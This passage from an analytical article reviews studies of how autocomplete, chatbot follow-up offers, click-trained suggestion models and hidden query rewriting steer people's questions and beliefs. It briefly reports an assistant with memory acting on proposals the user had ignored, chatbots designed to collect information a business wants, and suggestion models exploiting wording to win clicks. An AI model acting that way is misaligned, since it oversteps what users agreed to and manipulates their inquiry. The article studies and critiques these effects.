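Participants who saw suggestions also had to click one. In the fourth experiment, about a quarter of people shown four suggestions preferred to type their own words.

### The claim of 90/10

The largest shift in any group in the experiment was 48.9%, which would take a candidate from 50 votes in 100 to about 74. That falls short of the best-known claim from this work, that manipulating search suggestions can turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into more than 90/10.

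The 2023 paper gets to 90/10 by adding the shift among people who saw four positive suggestions (48.9%) to the shift among people who saw none (39.6%), for a winning margin of 88.5%. But these were different people, and the results favoured the same candidate in both groups, so it is hard to see what the sum represents. The 2018 paper added the shifts for four positive and four negative suggestions and got 79%. That makes more sense, since a voter might look up both candidates and find only praise for one and only criticism of the other. But nobody in the experiment did both searches, so it is unknown whether the second would shift people as much as the first.

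A simpler way to estimate the effect of hiding one negative suggestion is to compare people who saw it with people who saw a fourth positive suggestion in its place. If the vote starts even, the 2018 figures imply that the candidate would get 51 votes in 100 with the negative suggestion and 68 without it. The 2023 figures imply 46 and 74. These effects are still large, though well short of 90/10.

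The people who showed these effects knew almost nothing about the candidates. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average familiarity was 1.40 for Abbott and 1.20 for Gillard. Epstein replies that campaigns and algorithms target undecided voters, but grants that people who know little about the candidates tend to be easier to influence. Research on search results gives an idea of how much easier. According to Pacific Standard's *How Search Engine Rankings Affect Which Politicians People Vote For*, biased results moved 36% or more of undecided voters in a hypothetical election, but only about 11% during a real one in India, where most volunteers already knew of the candidates.

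Another objection is that each participant did a single search and voted again straight afterwards, so the effect might fade. Epstein's group argues that real voters see similar suggestions hundreds of times, which should make the influence stronger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, by Epstein, Newland and Tang, reports three experiments on simulated platforms, including Google and Twitter, in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger and larger shifts. That is a reasonable answer if the content always leans the same way, but during a campaign people also see advertisements, news and friends' posts that lean in other directions.

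The 2023 paper also estimates how many votes Google could have moved in the 2016 election by suppressing negative suggestions for Clinton. The calculation starts with 138.8 million voters and assumes that at least 20% were undecided six months earlier, that 60–80% of those used search engines for political information, and that 23% of those clicked on suggestions. This leaves 3.7 to 5 million people. The paper assumes that 40% of them shifted, or 1.48 to 2 million votes.

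That last step misapplies the group's own measure. A shift of 48.9% from an even split moves about 24 people in 100, not 40, and using 24 would cut the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million. The 23% figure, however, makes the estimate too low, because it is a share of searches, and over six months many more people would click on a suggestion at least once. More importantly, the calculation assumes that every other influence cancels out and that real search results match the suggestion as they did in the experiment. The result is an estimate of what might happen under those assumptions, but in the accompanying testimony Epstein told senators as fact that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton by various methods.

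No independent group appears to have repeated the fifth experiment. Researchers cite it, for example in *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search pages and AI-generated podcasts, but citations add no new evidence. The effect of result order has more support, though much of it comes from Epstein and collaborators. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* found a shift of 39.0% in a replication, close to the 37.1% found in an earlier experiment. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the work beyond voting, with 1,137 people.

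Another study of debated topics, *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), followed people through several queries and found that most attitude change came with the first one. If that holds generally, a suggestion at the start of a search matters more than one near the end. The researchers warn that participants may have guessed they were expected to change their minds, a risk whenever an experiment asks for the same opinion twice.

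### People already lean when they search

Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They argue that people word searches to fit what they already believe and search engines return pages that match those searches, so people change their minds less than they otherwise would. They call this the *narrow search effect*.

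A search engine can lead people to different conclusions without any political bias. Stafford explains in *Confirmation bias in search* that pages containing the phrase "health benefits" naturally overlap more with the query "health benefits of coriander" than other pages do. A relevance ranking places pages with more overlap higher.

Study 1a tested whether people's beliefs affect how they word searches. Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their views on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates, nuclear energy, bitcoin and the economic impact of coronavirus, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of terms leaned one way or the other, so most people worded their search neutrally. The lean correlated weakly with prior belief (correlations between 0.13 and 0.24).

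In Study 1b, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. Leaving them out made little difference, so people can slant a search without meaning to.

In Studies 2a to 2f, the researchers assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked what they believed about the topic. On all six topics, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

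A follow-up with 251 people tested whether the wording of a search term affects beliefs by itself. Each person saw one of three search terms, about caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but everyone saw the same results, which came from the search for both. Beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.52). This suggests that the query influenced beliefs through the pages it brought up.

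These are the most useful studies in the series for understanding autocomplete. Someone who accepts a suggestion is in much the same position as a participant who searches for an assigned term, and the results for each term came from Google rather than being chosen by hand, as they were in the work by Epstein's group. But participants couldn't choose their term, and the alternatives were direct opposites, whereas real suggestions are often much closer to what the person would have typed.

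Study 2g was closer to an ordinary search. The 674 participants chose a food or drink and typed their own query, but a custom search engine secretly showed them Google's results for either its "health benefits" or its "health risks". Afterwards, belief averaged 4.30 on a seven-point scale among those shown the benefits results and 3.62 among those shown the risks results. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97 standard deviations, which would be very large, but its test statistic implies about 0.35.

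Study 3 replaced Google with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. Its answers to slanted questions mentioned the other side. An answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The 774 participants still ended up with beliefs that matched the question's slant. For gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the gap in beliefs was about half a standard deviation. This was much smaller than with Google on nuclear energy (0.50 against 1.39), but larger on crime rates (0.53 against 0.29).

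Study 4 recorded the beliefs of 751 people about caffeine and asked each of them to write a search term. Half then searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Among those who used the broad term, it predicted a 0.55-point difference. The broad search therefore weakened the influence of earlier beliefs, but only slightly. People also kept their beliefs for reasons largely unrelated to how they searched.

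The effect can carry over into behaviour. In Study 5, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Taken at face value, these results also help to explain why the effect of autocomplete could be large for some people and hard to see in a population. Let $u$ be the share of searches in which a person uses a suggestion, $c$ the share of those in which the suggestion changed the question, and $d$ the resulting change in belief. Averaged over all searches, the effect is

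$$u \times c \times d$$

With $u = 0.23$ and $d = 0.5$ standard deviations, the average shift is 0.023 standard deviations if one accepted suggestion in five changes the question. The one in five is an invented figure. Few studies could detect an average that small, even though the affected people moved by half a standard deviation. If suggestions push people in opposite directions, the average will be smaller still. Neither the logs nor the belief experiments measure $c$, and without it nobody can work out how much autocomplete matters.

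### Broader results as a remedy

Searching again may not correct the slant of a first search. In Study 6, Leung and Urminsky asked some of 130 participants to do a second search about caffeine. Their final beliefs were no less closely tied to their original ones than those of people who searched once. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

Prompting people worked better than the paper's summary suggests. In Study 7, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and some were prompted to first consider how their beliefs might have differed had they used the opposite term. The prompt cut the gap between the two searches by nearly half, from 1.67 points to 0.87. The paper is right to call this insufficient, but a bigger difficulty is that users would have to stop and think like this before every search.

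The remaining studies changed the search results but not people's queries. In Study 8a, 333 people typed their own search about caffeine into a custom search engine, which returned Google's results for their own term, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both. People who saw results for both had views of caffeine that fell between those of people who saw only benefits and people who saw only risks. People who saw results for their own term were about as negative as those who saw only risks.

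Study 8b was about how thinking ability changes with age, a topic prompted by the debate over President Biden. Among 770 people, those who saw a balanced set of results were more positive about ageing than those who saw results for their own search (3.88 against 3.28). Study 9a alternated results for the person's own search term with results on both the risks and benefits of caffeine. The difference was 0.5 points among 193 people, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.036).

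In Study 9b, 793 people asked one of two chatbots built on ChatGPT their own question about age and mental ability. One chatbot had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in the same number of words. People who used the broader chatbot were again more positive about ageing afterwards (3.98 versus 3.40).

People did not rate the broader material as significantly less useful or relevant in any of these four studies. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% expressed interest in a "Search Broadly" button. This matters because a search company is unlikely to adopt a remedy that users dislike.

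However, the studies of broader results found that beliefs changed but did not check them against the evidence, so a more favourable view of caffeine or ageing may not be a more accurate one. Broader results can also do harm when one side of a question is mostly misinformation. Leung and Urminsky point out that a wider range of results about Barack Obama's place of birth would expose some people to false claims they had not asked about. They also expect less benefit on polarised topics, where people resist evidence against their side. Most of the topics they studied, such as caffeine, are ones people can change their minds about without much embarrassment.

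### When only the answer changes

A slanted answer can also sway people who asked a neutral question. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had a neutral query, such as "what should i know about raw milk?", and 12 results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of those results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

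The summary contained only facts already on the page. Even so, compared with the control group, attitudes were 0.25 standard deviations more favourable after a summary of benefits and 0.27 less favourable after a summary of harms. This difference of about half a standard deviation is similar to the one Leung and Urminsky found on three topics when people read ChatGPT's answers to opposite questions. The topics and scales differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a slanted answer to a neutral question can shift attitudes by a comparable amount.

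The summaries had less effect on what people intended to do. Summaries of harms lowered people's intention to consume the product or support the practice and changed their views on regulation, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries influenced attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries of benefits were more persuasive for people who knew less about the topic. Epstein's group similarly found that voters who know little about the candidates are easier to sway.

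The participants could not click on anything or write their own query, and the typical session lasted less than five minutes. Xu and colleagues deliberately held the question constant, but point out that real users' queries often reflect their existing beliefs. Someone who asks "why is raw milk good for you" could get both more favourable pages and a more favourable summary of them. The experiment cannot show whether those two influences would add to each other, or whether a balanced summary could offset some of the question's slant.

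## Follow-up questions that chatbots offer

After answering, a chatbot often suggests what to ask next. Someone who has asked whether to become vegan might see a button reading "What would a week of vegan meals look like?", or a closing sentence that offers to write a shopping list. For the average person in the panel that Iannelli and Ai studied, 34.1% of chatbot sessions included no other logged web page, so the logs show no search or website visit between one question and the next.

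### How a model writes the next question

*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the suggestion buttons in the AI assistant of Baidu, the Chinese search company. A language model receives the person's latest question, the answer, the earlier conversation, queries from similar past conversations, and a profile that can include age and interests. It then writes a short list of new questions. In general use, the assistant shows three of them.

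Clicking a suggested question sends it as if the user had typed it, so the model has to write it from the user's point of view, as in "Can I get enough iron without meat?" rather than "Are you worried about iron?"

Engineers then train the model to write suggestions that people choose. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, give the objective for a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok:

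$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to maximise}\quad \operatorname{average}_{h}\big[\,\mathrm{CTR}(S)\,\big],\qquad S=\pi_\theta(h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable settings $\theta$, and $S$ is the list of three suggestions it writes. CTR, the click-through rate, is the probability that the person clicks on any of them. The aim is to maximize this probability, averaged over all conversations.

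Clicks are a noisy record of what people want, and as with autocomplete, people tend to click whatever comes first. Yin and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which someone had skipped the first suggestion and clicked a later one, and they treated the clicked suggestion as preferred to an earlier one. They trained a second model on these pairs to predict which of two suggestions people would prefer, then used its scores to train the first model. In a live test, the finished system raised the click-through rate by 34% in relative terms.

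### What clicks reward

An objective like this rewards a click regardless of what follows, so a suggestion that helps someone settle their question scores no higher than one that distracts them from it. Yin and colleagues also found that people preferred some suggestions over others with similar meanings but slightly different wording. A model can learn to exploit these preferences, so the team added rules and separate quality scores to the reward.

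Training for clicks can also make the suggestions more alike. The Baidu system scores a whole list $Y$ by adding up the predicted click rate $\hat{p}$ of each question $q_j$ in it:

$$r(Y)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}(q_j)$$

Suppose our would-be vegan has just read a balanced answer, and the chatbot can offer one of two lists of follow-up questions. I have invented the predicted click rates here to show how the sum works. The first list offers a week of meals (0.12), some easy dinners (0.11) and a shopping list (0.10). The second offers the same week of meals (0.12), a question about iron (0.07) and one about why people give up veganism (0.04). The first list has the higher total, 0.33 to 0.23, although all three of its questions assume that the person has already decided.

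During training, the model writes several lists of suggestions for the same conversation. The researchers pair a high-scoring list with a low-scoring one and adjust the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. When they scored the lists on predicted clicks alone, the click-through rate for general questions rose by 60% and the suggestions became more relevant. But the diversity score, which measures how much the suggestions in a list differ in meaning, fell from 85.6 to 65.7.

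The researchers then excluded lists with little variety and added training pairs that favoured the more varied of two lists with similar click scores. Diversity recovered to 86.0, and the gain in clicks grew to 70%. So a company can avoid this kind of narrowing without losing clicks. But a meal plan, a restaurant guide and a list of vegan shoes could count as diverse even though all three assume the decision has already been made.

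### Training for quality instead

A click-based system needs a lot of clicks. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, note that the Baidu team relied on more than 20 million interaction records, which a newly launched assistant doesn't have. For a shopping assistant at Alibaba, they used a language model to judge each suggestion $s$ on three qualities and multiplied the scores:

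$$r(s)=r_{\text{ans}}(s)\cdot r_{\text{fact}}(s)\cdot r_{\text{info}}(s)$$

The first score measures whether the assistant can answer the question, the second whether the question is based on accurate product knowledge, and the third whether it adds something to the conversation. The scores are multiplied together, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A question about a feature the product doesn't have should therefore score zero, even if many people would click on it.

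The share of user queries for which every suggestion passed all three tests rose from 36.7% before training to 86.1% afterwards. Another language model graded the suggestions, and it agreed with human judges on about 90% of a sample of 500. This is strong evidence that the training achieved its aim, though the tests used the same three criteria as the reward.

The system still depends partly on clicks. Its training began with lists of suggestions in which people had clicked one, and the researchers also judged its success by engagement and sales. Compared with a simpler version, it raised a measure of chat activity by 6.81% and the value of sales by 12.81%. The definition of quality also fits a shop's needs. A question such as "Which vegan protein powder costs less than $30?" adds a budget and is easy for the assistant to answer. "Do I need protein powder at all?" might help the customer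 more, but it could lose points for being outside the shop's scope.

### How often people follow an offer

Chatbots also make offers in the text of their answers. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), a study of people looking for research data, reports that ChatGPT made an offer in 84.75% of its responses when people searched freely and in all of them during a guided task. For Perplexity, an AI search engine, the figures were 2.94% and 22.78%.

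*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) has the best public data on how people respond to follow-up questions from chatbots. The researchers paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a user message and a reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. The analysis covers 756,000 of them, up to October 2025.

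The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the end of each ChatGPT reply with the user's next message. ChatGPT proposed a direction for the conversation in 42.9% of turns. The user followed it in 18.3% of turns and didn't in 24.6%, so users followed about 43% of the proposals.

People followed a suggestion at least once in 42.3% of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 34.4% where they used it as an assistant for tasks and 25.3% where they used it as an adviser. So someone asking ChatGPT for advice on going vegan may be harder to redirect than someone chatting about their day, although differences in topic could also explain the gap.

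### Testing the 43%

The 43% figure covers more than suggested questions, because Karnam and colleagues also counted a request for information as steering and an answer to it as success. Replying "34" when ChatGPT asks your age counts the same as accepting a vegan meal plan. They did not report the two separately, so the share of suggested questions that people accepted could be higher or lower than 43%.

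GPT-4o's steering labels are also rough. People checked 262 turns from 50 conversations and found that 75% of the labels were right. The 25% error rate is larger than the whole category of followed suggestions, at 18.3%. The errors may largely cancel out, but without a breakdown by label, we can't tell whether they make the 43% too high or too low.

The method has a clearer bias because it counts only offers that got a reply. If someone reads an offer and closes the window, the offer does not count as declined. The researchers excluded single-turn conversations for this reason, but the last answer in a longer conversation has no reply either. The data contained 825,000 turns in 138,000 conversations, so about one answer in six got no reply. If those answers contained offers as often as the others, people followed about 36% of all offers, compared with 43% of the offers that got a reply.

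On some services the gap would be much larger. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site for comparing chatbots, and found that people asked a second question in only about 23% of them. Visitors there know they are testing models, so they have less reason to continue than someone with a real problem. By contrast, the donors in the ChatGPT study averaged six turns per conversation. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their habits may not match those of occasional users.

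### Did people become easier to steer?

Karnam and colleagues also report that the share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The increase is believable, but its size is uncertain. The paper describes the figures as shares of conversations, while the accompanying chart shows the average share of each participant's turns. The paper also says that conversations without any suggestions remained the majority throughout. If so, the share could approach 50% only if people followed a suggestion in nearly every conversation that contained one.

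Even a real rise of this size would not mean that people had become more willing to follow. Let $o$ be the share of answers that contain an offer, $a$ the share of offers that people follow, and $n$ the number of replies in a conversation. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one followed offer is

$$1-(1-oa)^n$$

If a conversation has five replies and $a$ stays at 43%, offers in 5% of replies would lead people to follow at least one in about 10% of conversations. Offers in 30% of replies would raise that share to about 50%. More frequent offers could therefore account for the whole increase. Longer conversations would also raise the share, because they give people more chances to accept an offer.

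Early on, more participants had at least one conversation in which they only declined offers than had at least one in which they followed any. By early 2025 the two shares had converged, which might suggest that willingness to follow offers did change. But the shares would tend to converge anyway as offers become more common, because most active users will eventually have conversations of both kinds. A better test would compare the share of offers that people followed before and after the release, separately for suggestions and requests for information.

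The data also end before OpenAI changed how ChatGPT makes some of its offers. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announced an update to what was then ChatGPT's most-used model. Later that month, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business*, the company released another update to cut "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". With fewer teasers, people might follow fewer offers, or they might find the remaining offers more useful and follow them more often.

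### Following, ignoring and influence

Someone who accepts a chatbot's offer of a shopping list may have been about to ask for one, so the offer has not necessarily changed their question. In other cases a change is easier to see. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google Search for eight days and write about it in a diary. One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient (carbohydrate, protein and fat) a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT supplied a meal plan and offered a grocery list, which the participant accepted. A Google user with a similar question ended up on a dietitian's blog that explained the recommended proportions.

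More broadly, people took away ready-made items such as meal plans and grocery lists in 47% of the ChatGPT diary entries and 6% of the Google ones. Yet only 4 of the 98 ChatGPT entries described following a line of inquiry the software had suggested, compared with 7 of 140 for Google. The ChatGPT rate is far below the rate in the donated histories, perhaps because people don't think a quick "yes" to an offer is worth recording. Much of the shift towards meal plans also came from the answers themselves.

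If an assistant has a memory, an offer that the user ignores can also affect what it does later. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built test histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches, and the user either accepts it or moves on. In that example, a sales pitch arrives weeks later. One combination of model and memory system acted on ignored proposals 26% of the time. When the researchers added the text of the proposals to its memory, without recording whether the user had agreed, the rate rose to 53%. The cases were constructed, so the rates in ordinary use are unknown, but they show that an assistant can later treat a suggestion as an instruction even though a chat log would count it as declined.

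### Asking the user a question

Suggesting a question to the user and asking the user one can look alike on the screen. "What would a week of vegan meals look like?" gives the user a new question to pursue. When a chatbot asks "Have you ever been anaemic?", it requests a fact that only the user knows, without changing the user's original question. This is closer to what Taylor's librarians did. Some follow-ups do both. For example, "Would you like recipes or a meal plan?" asks the user to choose, but either answer steers the conversation towards cooking.

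Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested an assistant at Google that asked people for context about their own health concerns. In a first study with 10 people, one version asked at least four clarifying questions before answering, and 8 preferred it to a version that answered at once. In a second study, the assistant gave long answers with questions scattered through them or at the end, and only 1 person in 10 answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, so that the questions stood alone in the conversation.

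In the main experiment, 130 participants each used the context-seeking assistant and an ordinary version of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. In the conversations that participants chose to share, the first reply contained a clarifying question 87.7% of the time with the context-seeking assistant and 8.0% with the ordinary one.

With the context-seeking assistant, people more often supplied details about themselves, such as "I have painful itching", whereas with the ordinary one they more often asked it to expand on its answer or moved to another topic. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the context-seeking assistant and 3.29 with the ordinary one. Other health conversations did not differ significantly in length. By Karnam and colleagues' measure, most of those details would count as successful steering,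 even though they helped the assistant deal with the person's original question.

Participants rated the context-seeking assistant as more helpful, more relevant in its questions and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference when asked which assistant they would use for a future topic. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the ratings may partly reflect the extra column rather than the questions. The experiment measured people's impressions and did not test whether they ended up better informed or healthier.

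A much smaller test had a similar result. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026) compared asking shoppers zero, one or two questions before recommending products. Of 12 participants, 9 ranked two questions best and 10 ranked zero worst. Some said the questions brought up requirements they had left out, such as budget. This is an advantage over click-trained suggestions, which are more likely to build on what the person has already said.

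Questions to the user can still narrow an inquiry. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a smart-home system asked whether to give a reminder "just this once, or every time". The researchers concluded that these two options constrained how people thought about the timing, since someone might want a reminder only on workdays. A question may also serve someone other than the user. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes customer-service chatbots that collect information a business wants. The model is instructed to answer the customer first, write a smooth transition, and then ask for that information. The customer could mistake this for an assistant seeking context.

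### Does chat widen what people can ask?

Chatbots may narrow people's questions, but people can also ask them things that would be useless to type into a search box. For example, someone can ask how to become vegan given their anaemia, their budget and a partner who does the cooking.

In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate how many ChatGPT messages a search engine could plausibly have answered. They applied it to 234,839 conversations from 2023 to 2025, and it put only 21% of messages in that group. They conclude that generative AI expands the range of inquiry beyond what search engines can readily support.

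Most of the 79% is weak evidence for that conclusion. Heavy use outside the searchable group consisted mainly of requests to create images, write fiction, play a role or edit text. Someone who wants a paragraph edited isn't asking a question that a search engine failed to answer. Advice-seeking was one of only 4 topics out of 24 that were more common among the searchable messages. The classifier also labeled a message searchable only if its confidence was at least 90%, so doubtful cases raised the other group's share.

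The finding that non-searchable messages cover a broader range of subjects is weaker still. The researchers represented each message as a point in a mathematical space, where messages with similar meanings lie close together, and measured each group's breadth as the distance from its centre to its farthest point. This distance was 1.083 for non-searchable messages and 1.042 for searchable ones. A single unusual message can determine the maximum, and the larger group has more chances to contain one. When the researchers used the 95th percentile instead, which excludes the farthest 5% of messages, the distance was 1.0329 for both groups.

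Their data also contain a sign of narrowing. The diversity of people's messages fell by 4.6% between the start of a conversation and the 70th turn, and in a sample of conversations, people's follow-ups seemed to depend heavily on the previous answer. But few conversations last that long, and people normally become more specific as they work through a problem. When answers were one standard deviation more varied, the messages that followed were 0.5% more varied, a small correlation that the topic could explain. Yu and colleagues had no search logs from the same period, so they could not compare what people asked ChatGPT with what those people would have typed into Google.

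*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment that placed AI answers above ordinary results in a news search. Readers encountered a broader range of topics, including less popular ones, but did not start asking about less popular topics. The share of follow-up searches made without opening an article rose by 11 percentage points.

Whether the user or the AI starts the conversation may also matter. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested a chat tool for people browsing with only a vague aim. When users had to start the conversation, they did not explore more broadly than with a search box by a statistically significant margin. When the AI started it, everyone took part and users found the tool about half as much effort to use. They did not feel less in control, although people can feel in control while choosing among questions they would never have thought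 of.

The nutrition diaries contain some of the clearest examples of questions that suit chat better than search. People using ChatGPT began with a narrow or specific question in 33% of entries, compared with 4% for Google. One person gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each macronutrient to eat. A search engine could not easily answer that directly for someone who wants to know what to eat. Mittal and colleagues see starting with narrow questions as a loss of exploration, and it may be one for people learning about nutrition in general.

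The ChatGPT group scored lower on the final knowledge test than the Google group, averaging 11.62 against 12.86, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study, so the groups that took the test may no longer have been comparable.

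## Query rewriting that the user does not see

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, a language model usually rewrites the person's words into one or more queries. A search engine returns pages for those queries, and the model writes its answer from those pages. People can ignore an autocomplete list or a follow-up suggestion, but they can't reject a query they don't see, and they normally see only the answer, often with links.

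Rewriting queries is useful because people's words often differ from the words on the pages they need, and because a long chat message makes a poor search query. The risk is that the system searches for the answer to a slightly different question and nobody notices.

### Five ways to rewrite a question

Suppose our would-be vegan asks, "Should I become vegan, given that I have been anaemic before?" Here are made-up examples of what five common methods might search for.

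| Method | What the system searches for |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | is a vegan diet safe after anaemia |
| Added terms | the original question, plus "iron deficiency", "plant-based diet", "B12", "supplements" |
| Hypothetical answer | "People who have had anaemia can follow a vegan diet if they eat enough iron and have regular blood tests…" |
| Self-contained follow-up (after "And what about my partner?") | vegan diet when one partner eats meat |
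| Fan-out | "vegan diet anaemia", "plant foods high in iron", "best iron supplements for vegans" |

In paraphrasing, a language model restates the question in words that suit a search engine. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changed short factual questions. On average, the rewritten queries kept 57% of the original terms, and nearly half of their words were new (3.8 of 8.3). Names of people, places and works stayed intact in 72.5% of cases.

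Most of these changes look harmless. "When was The Private Life of Helen of Troy published?" became a question about the book's publication date, which has the same answer. Questions about decisions are harder to paraphrase. The rewritten query "Is a vegan diet safe after anaemia" drops the "should I", and a complete answer to it would still leave the person to weigh the ethics, the cost and the effect on the partner who cooks.

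Query expansion keeps the original question and adds related terms. This helps most with search engines that match words, since a useful page on plant-based diets and iron deficiency may contain neither "vegan" nor "anaemic". But the added terms count towards each page's score. If three of the four added terms are about nutrition, pages on nutrition will tend to rank above pages on other topics. Some systems take the extra terms from the top results of a first search, which works only if those results are on topic.

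Searching with a hypothetical answer is a stranger idea. In a method called HyDE, a language model first writes a passage that might answer the question. A second model, $E$, turns the passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then looks for real pages with similar numbers. If $h$ is the made-up passage and $d$ is a page, the page's score is

$$\text{score}(d)=\operatorname{sim}\big(E(h),\,E(d)\big)$$

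where $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how close the two lists are. An ordinary search of this kind would use the question itself in place of $h$. The passage can help even if it contains mistakes, because it resembles the pages the system is looking for more than a short question does, and the system only uses it to search.

Some mistakes do change the subject, though. When Goyal and colleagues asked where Cesare Mori was born, the model wrote a passage about where Cesare Borgia died. HyDE would then search for pages about the wrong man. A related method, Query2Doc, puts the original question in front of the passage, so the search would still include Mori's name. A hypothetical answer can also be one-sided, like the one in the table, which assumes that the diet is manageable. This might bring up more pages that agree with the answer, but Goyal and colleagues tested factual questions, so their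 results don't show whether it does.

In a conversation, the system also has to make follow-up questions self-contained. A search engine can't use "And what about my partner?" without context, so a model uses the earlier messages to fill in what is missing. It has to infer whether the person is asking if the diet is safe for the partner or how to share meals with someone who eats meat. It also has to infer that the user has anaemia, not the partner. People have a fair chance of noticing a wrong inference here, because the answer will be about the wrong thing.

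### How fan-out sets the agenda

Google's *AI in Search*, which announced AI Mode's US launch in May 2025, described query fan-out as splitting a question into subtopics and "issuing a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". A more thorough version, Deep Search, can run hundreds of searches. According to Search Engine Journal, Google has not disclosed how many searches a typical AI Mode question triggers, and outside estimates of 8 to 12 are unconfirmed.

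The system then has to merge the results. Google has not published its method, but a common one, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each page a score of

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is the page's rank in search $i$, and searches that don't return the page add nothing. A page that comes third in three searches scores 3/63, or about 0.048. A page that comes first in only one search scores 1/61, or about 0.016. So a page on iron that does fairly well in all three searches in the table would easily beat the best page from a single search on animal ethics, had there been one.

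The choice of subtopics therefore affects how much weight the answer gives to each consideration. All three searches in the table are about iron, and two are worded as if the person will go vegan. The answer could be accurate and thorough about iron but leave out everything else, and the person might never notice. But fan-out can also broaden a question. If someone asks "why is veganism bad", a system that also searches for the benefits would return some of the evidence that the wording leaves out. Leung and Urminsky found that broader results of this kind shift people's beliefs.

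Fan-out can also bring in facts the person didn't mention. In the same announcement, Google said AI Mode would soon use people's past searches and, if they opted in, their Gmail. In its example, someone looking for things to do in Nashville might see restaurants with outdoor seating because of earlier bookings. This could save them from spelling out what they like, but it could also steer them toward what they usually choose when they want to try something new. Google said it would show people when it used such information and let them disconnect it.

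### What four chatbots searched for

The best public evidence on how chatbots rewrite queries is *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a September 2026 study by Amani, Lee and colleagues. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 people, extending Karnam and colleagues' ChatGPT data through the same kind of data donation. The chatbots searched the web in about 6% of turns, a share that rose over time.

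| Chatbot | Turns with a web search | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42,273 | 3.07 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 1,696 | 1.80 | 16.6 |
| Grok | 3,004 | 4.55 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1,730 | 2.63 | 14.4 |

The averages cover only turns with recorded queries. For ChatGPT, the totals imply about 15,700 such turns, just over a third of the turns in which it searched. If the other turns differed, the true average could be higher or lower than 3.07.

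ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one, read the results and then wrote the next. People may bring different questions to each chatbot, so Amani and colleagues also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company through its API. On the prompts for which all four models searched, the OpenAI model averaged 2.12 queries, Claude 2.85, DeepSeek 3.18 and Grok 4.14. Grok still sent the most queries, but Claude now sent more than the OpenAI model. The number of queries therefore depends on the product and its instructions as well as on the question.

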